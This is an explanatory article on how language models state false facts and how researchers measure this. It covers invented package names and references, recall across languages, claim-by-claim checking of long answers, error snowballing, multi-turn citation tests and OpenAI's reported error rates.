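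An invented package can be more dangerous than an invented paper, because an attacker can publish malicious software under its name. The attack works only if models keep inventing the same name, and they often do. When the researchers took prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. Repeating a prompt is therefore a useful check on references but a much weaker one on package names.

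### The same facts in different languages

A model may know a fact in one language and fail to produce it in another. ECLeKTic, a 2025 benchmark from Google researchers, tests this with questions about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. Models must answer each question from memory, both in that language and in the other 11. Even when they answered correctly in the first language, they often failed in another. They had evidently stored the fact, which suggests a failure of recall.

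In the test by Aijaz and colleagues, Gemma 4 12B recalled slightly more facts about Arab culture when asked in English than in Arabic, with or without thinking, even though the facts came from Arabic Wikipedia. The model may have learned many of these facts from English text, or it may recall facts better in English regardless of the language it learned them in. The true gap is smaller if the grader wrongly rejected more answers in Arabic than in English.

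The language of the question made less difference than the choice of facts. Even in English, Gemma failed to show knowledge of about 90% of the facts. Translating a question into English won't help much if hardly anyone has written about the subject. References show a similar weakness in local knowledge. Naser cites a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues in which more than 80% of references were hallucinated when the prompts concerned lower-income countries.

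A model that is less accurate in a language gives more false answers in it, unless it abstains often enough to make up the difference. In the Arabic test, gpt-oss-120B almost never declined to answer, so nearly every gap in its knowledge led to a false answer. A more cautious model with the same knowledge could have avoided most of them.

Arabic is far from the worst case, since it has a large Wikipedia and hundreds of millions of speakers. Models have seen much less text in most of the world's languages and probably know fewer local facts in them. They may also give more false answers if their training to abstain doesn't carry over to those languages, but accuracy scores alone can't show whether that happens.

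## How do false facts arise in long answers and everyday use?

Short factual tests cover one fact at a time, but an ordinary reply may state dozens. Marking the whole reply right or wrong would give a biography with one wrong date the same score as one that is largely invented. Researchers therefore split a long answer into single claims, check each one against a source, and report the share that the source supports, which is called the reply's precision.

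For example, the sentence "Oasis formed in Manchester in 1991 and released its first album, *Definitely Maybe*, in 1994" makes four claims: where the band formed, when it formed, what its first album was and when the album came out. If a model wrote 1992 instead of 1991, three of the four claims would be right, for a precision of 75%. A checker that treated the sentence as one claim would give it zero. Scores from methods that split text differently therefore can't be compared directly.

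### Why high precision still leaves errors

If 95% of a model's claims are correct, a biography with 30 claims contains 1.5 false ones on average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

| Precision | Average false claims in 30 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 96% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 79% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99.8% | 0.06 | 6% |

Errors tend to occur together, as they do with questions that need several facts, so the real chance is probably lower. If every flawed biography contained at least three false claims, an average of 1.5 per biography would mean that at most half were flawed.

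A shorter reply is less likely to contain an error. At 95% precision, a reply with 10 claims has a 40% chance of at least one error, but it gives the reader 20 fewer facts than a reply with 30 claims. Many tests therefore also measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that a reply includes.

Declined requests also complicate the comparison. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models from 2023 and 2024 a set of tasks that included writing biographies. Llama 2 70B declined 35% of the biography requests, and 34% of the claims in the biographies it wrote were unsupported. Llama 2 13B wrote every biography, and 51% of its claims were unsupported. When the researchers gave no credit for declined requests, the smaller model scored higher, at 0.49 against 0.43.

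### How the checking has changed

Claim-by-claim scoring of long answers began in 2023 with FActScore, which tested biographies. Its way of extracting claims doesn't work for other subjects, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). In 2024, LongFact extended the approach to many topics. Its checker, SAFE, uses a language model to rewrite each claim so it makes sense alone, run up to five Google searches, and decide whether the results support the claim.

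SAFE also discards claims it considers irrelevant to the prompt, and critics found that this removed many claims worth checking. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims, so it would leave out the statement that Oasis was the best band of its time. It also uses the surrounding sentences, because "it came out in 1994" can't be checked without knowing what "it" is.

SAFE also reads only the short extracts shown in search results, so it may miss evidence in a table or footnote and mark a true claim as unsupported. The checker in *HalluHard* opens the full source, including PDFs, and keeps searching until a language model judges the evidence sufficient or it reaches a set limit. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it matched human judgments about content 88% of the time, compared with 82% for SAFE. The two human judges agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, so no checker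 could have matched both on every claim.

Researchers are still changing how they split answers into parts for checking. *ElementCheck* (2026) checks factual elements within each sentence instead of rewriting the reply as separate claims, because the rewriting can introduce errors. *TriQua* (2026) tries to keep the units small while preserving the context they need. The older tests remain in use, but they have become easy for leading models. *HalluHard* reports that models in the GPT-5 family can have an error rate of about 1% on LongFact even without searching the web.

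### Where in a reply the errors fall

False claims become more common toward the end of a long answer, at least in open-weight models. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured this in 11 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives results for four sizes of Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of prompts for long factual answers. The rates for the end of an answer are calculated from Chakrabarti's estimates of the starting rate and the relative rise.

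| Model | Unsupported claims at the start | Unsupported claims at the end | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 72% | 14% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38% | 57% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 42% | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 28% | 153% |

The largest model was still more accurate at the end of its replies than the smallest was at the start, so Chakrabarti's conclusion from the relative rise, that bigger models are less reliable, is misleadingly worded. The relative rise is large partly because the starting rate is so low. In percentage points, the increase was about 9 for the smallest model and between 17 and 21 for the other three, and it did not grow steadily with model size above 1.7 billion parameters.

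The order in which models present facts could explain some of the increase. A biography usually opens with what a person is best known for, and models are most accurate about widely documented facts. If the obscure details come later, the error rate will rise even if the length of the reply doesn't itself cause errors.

Models also get some kinds of detail wrong more often than others. Numbers were wrong far more often than names in the ChatGPT biographies that *HalluEntity* examined. In *HalluHard*, models often named a real source but attached a claim that the source did not support. One model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said its questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", although the test's writers chose questions whose answers would not change. The *HalluHard* researchers suggest this happens because a paper's title appears in many places online, while its details often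 appear only in the full text.

Long answers about obscure subjects also contain more unsupported claims. Checkers found support for 75% of Qwen3 32B's claims on LongFact++, but only 37% on WildHallucinations, which asks about people and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots. Some unsupported claims may be true, so the gap overstates the difference in accuracy if checkers find less evidence about obscure subjects.

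*HalluHard* also compared obscure subjects with invented ones, using short questions about artworks and research papers. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented, and made up more answers when it was real but little known, such as a painting in a local gallery. The researchers think the training text contains a little information about the real items, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to answer correctly.

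### Does one false statement lead to another?

A model conditions each new token on everything it has already written, including its mistakes. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models sometimes make false claims to justify earlier ones. For example, a model may be asked whether 7,411 is prime. It is, so if the model first answers "no" and then has to explain why, any factors it gives will be false.

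ChatGPT and GPT-4 identified 67% and 87% of their own mistakes when asked about them separately, so missing knowledge cannot explain those mistakes. When Ravichander and colleagues reused these kinds of question and required a yes or no first, GPT-4 answered wrongly 86% of the time. This kind of snowballing is probably less common now, because models that think before answering can try the division first.

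Chakrabarti looked for snowballing in ordinary factual writing. In Qwen3 8B, 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of claims that followed an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.71. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the two rates were 74% and about 80%, a ratio of 1.08. The smaller model's ratio could not have reached 1.71, because 74% multiplied by 1.71 is more than 100%, but its gap in percentage points was also smaller, at 6 compared with 21 for Qwen3 8B.

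Neighboring claims are usually about the same thing, so a model that knows little about someone's early career may make several errors in a row without one causing the next. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking at replies that contained both supported and unsupported claims. This excludes subjects a model gets entirely wrong, but errors could still cluster in a difficult passage of an otherwise easy biography.

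In another experiment, Chakrabarti changed how models continued after they began to go wrong. A stronger model scored the possible next tokens, and the software lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models' disagreement was far from average. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the reply by 35 to 74% across six models. Making the change only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21 to 60% of the second errors.

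These results are good evidence that a reply can recover after a false statement, but weaker evidence that the false statement causes the next one, because the intervention brings in information from a stronger model. A more direct test would replace the false claim with the true one, let the same model continue without help, and count the later errors.

Repeated sampling is less useful for detecting these later errors because the model's answers vary less. Semantic entropy, a measure of that variation, was 28 to 34% lower for errors that directly followed another error than for the first error in a run. For example, once a reply has given someone the wrong profession, the model may consistently name the wrong employer.

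The largest model in Chakrabarti's study has 32 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the leading commercial models. *HalluHard* offers some evidence about commercial models from late 2025. Between 3 and 20% of the incorrect references that models gave in their first reply appeared again later in the conversation. This figure covers only repeated errors, not new ones.

### Was the right fact in the training text?

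Ravichander and colleagues searched large collections of training text to find out where false claims might have come from. They sorted the errors into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the text, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the text contained the false claim, or a true one that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** the text contained neither, so the model made the claim up.

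The mix of error types depended on the subject. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was usually in the training text, so most of these errors were type A. This is consistent with the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues later found in stronger models, though a model may not have stored a fact that appears in its training text.

Invented software packages were often type B errors, with between 38 and 72% of the false names appearing in the training text, depending on the model. Some were files private to one project, and others were outdated packages or parts of a larger package. A model that recommends one of them has learned a real name without learning that outsiders can't install it.

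A third task asked models to describe meetings between historical figures whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and the engineer James Watt. Type B errors were rare because the two names seldom appeared in the same document. The researchers counted an error as type A if the text gave both people's dates. But a model would have had to compare those dates to avoid the error, so some type A errors are failures of reasoning.

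Of the models in these searches, only OLMo had public training data. For the Llama and GPT models, the researchers searched public collections that resemble what the developers may have used. Whether a false package name appears in such a collection doesn't establish whether it was in the model's own training text. The percentages are therefore rough, but they make it unlikely that all false claims have the same cause.

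### Conversations with several turns

*HalluHard* tests language models in longer conversations. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions on law, research, medicine or programming, then a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim fails if the source is wrong or does not support it.

The table shows the share of claims that failed, except for programming, where it shows the share of replies with an invented package, function or installation command.

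| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

On research questions without search, 39% of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference and 84% had content that the source did not support. Search reduced these rates to 7% and 30%. The 84% figure doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false, because a true claim also fails if the model attributes it to a paper that doesn't contain it. A model working from memory must recall both the fact and where it appeared.

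In the three subjects that required citations, failure rates rose in later turns. The researchers attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, but the follow-up questions may also have asked for finer detail. In programming, however, the rate fell as conversations moved from broad requests to fixing particular functions.

### Everyday use, with and without search

OpenAI has tested its models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access checks the replies for factual errors, which gives both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one major error. OpenAI reported that, with browsing on, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were wrong, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5 with thinking. GPT-5's replies contained about seven correct claims on average, far fewer than a 30-claim biography.

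OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, is the latest OpenAI card discussed here that reports on prompts like these. The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra use harder prompts. The table combines secondhand reports of the results. *GPT‑5.2* by stephenvantran (2025) repeats figures that Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation, and Aigazine gives the share of replies with a major error. Both give 5.8% for GPT-5.2 with browsing, so the figures without browsing are probably shares of replies too.

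| Model, with thinking | Browsing off | Browsing on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.7% | 8.8% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.9% | 5.8% | 47% |

If the columns do match, letting a model search reduced the number of replies with major errors by between a third and a little over half. Some of the remaining errors may come from unreliable pages or from misreading good ones. Others may come from memory, since a model may not search when it appears to have the answer in memory.

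Errors were much rarer when counted by claim. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong with browsing on, and OpenAI puts the rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. *Introducing GPT-5.2* adds that replies with errors were 30% less common than for GPT-5.1, with search on and thinking time set to the maximum, which is more than most people use.

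Figures from different OpenAI reports shouldn't be combined to measure progress. For GPT-5 with thinking and browsing, the earlier chart puts the error rate at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of replies, while Aigazine's figures are 1.1% and 7.3%. The rate for claims is lower but the rate for replies is higher, which suggests that OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or what it counts as a claim or a major error.

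For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also simulated use by having the model continue past ChatGPT conversations, and described the rate of fabricated facts as "very low". That check looks for misconduct in the model's thinking, so it could easily miss a wrong date if the thinking showed no sign of doubt. It therefore doesn't measure how often replies are false.

### Why harder tests give higher rates

*HalluHard* and OpenAI tested versions of the same model and got very different results. With search, 48.8% of GPT-5.2's medical claims failed in *HalluHard*, while OpenAI found errors in 0.8% of its claims on ordinary prompts. *HalluHard* deliberately uses questions that require specialized information, and it also counts a claim as failed if it cites the wrong source. Most people's questions are easier, and a correct answer is still useful to them even if its citation is wrong.

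Building a test from past failures also raises error rates, as it does in short factual tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests models on conversations in which users had reported an error by an earlier model. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in real use, and reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions released in August, reports tests on conversations that users had flagged, other fact-heavy prompts, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. This is good evidence of improvement on difficult prompts, but it doesn't show that everyday errors fell by the same proportion.

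A low percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the test was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal benchmark, but does not describe the questions or what the percentages are a share of. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that Astra's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

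Even a low error rate adds up in everyday use. If 5.8% of replies contain a major error, 58,000 in every million do. Someone who receives 12 replies has about an even chance of getting at least one with a major error, assuming errors in different replies are independent.

### Do users notice?

The harm depends partly on whether people notice the errors, and there is little direct evidence of how often they do. OpenAI's flagged conversations show that some users notice and report false statements, but its system cards don't give the share of errors that users catch. A wrong but plausible birth year that nobody questioned would not be included in a test built from those conversations. A new model could therefore make far fewer of the errors that users report without improving as much on the ones they miss.

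Experts do not reliably catch false facts. The specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* rarely noticed false details in references, and some authors submit papers with invented references.

Checking a reply properly also takes a long time. In *HalluHard*, two postgraduate students checked ten replies about research. The work took about ten hours, or about an hour per reply and five minutes per claim, because the students first had to understand the papers that the replies cited. Looking up a birthday is much quicker, but a user must first suspect that it is wrong or decide to check it anyway.
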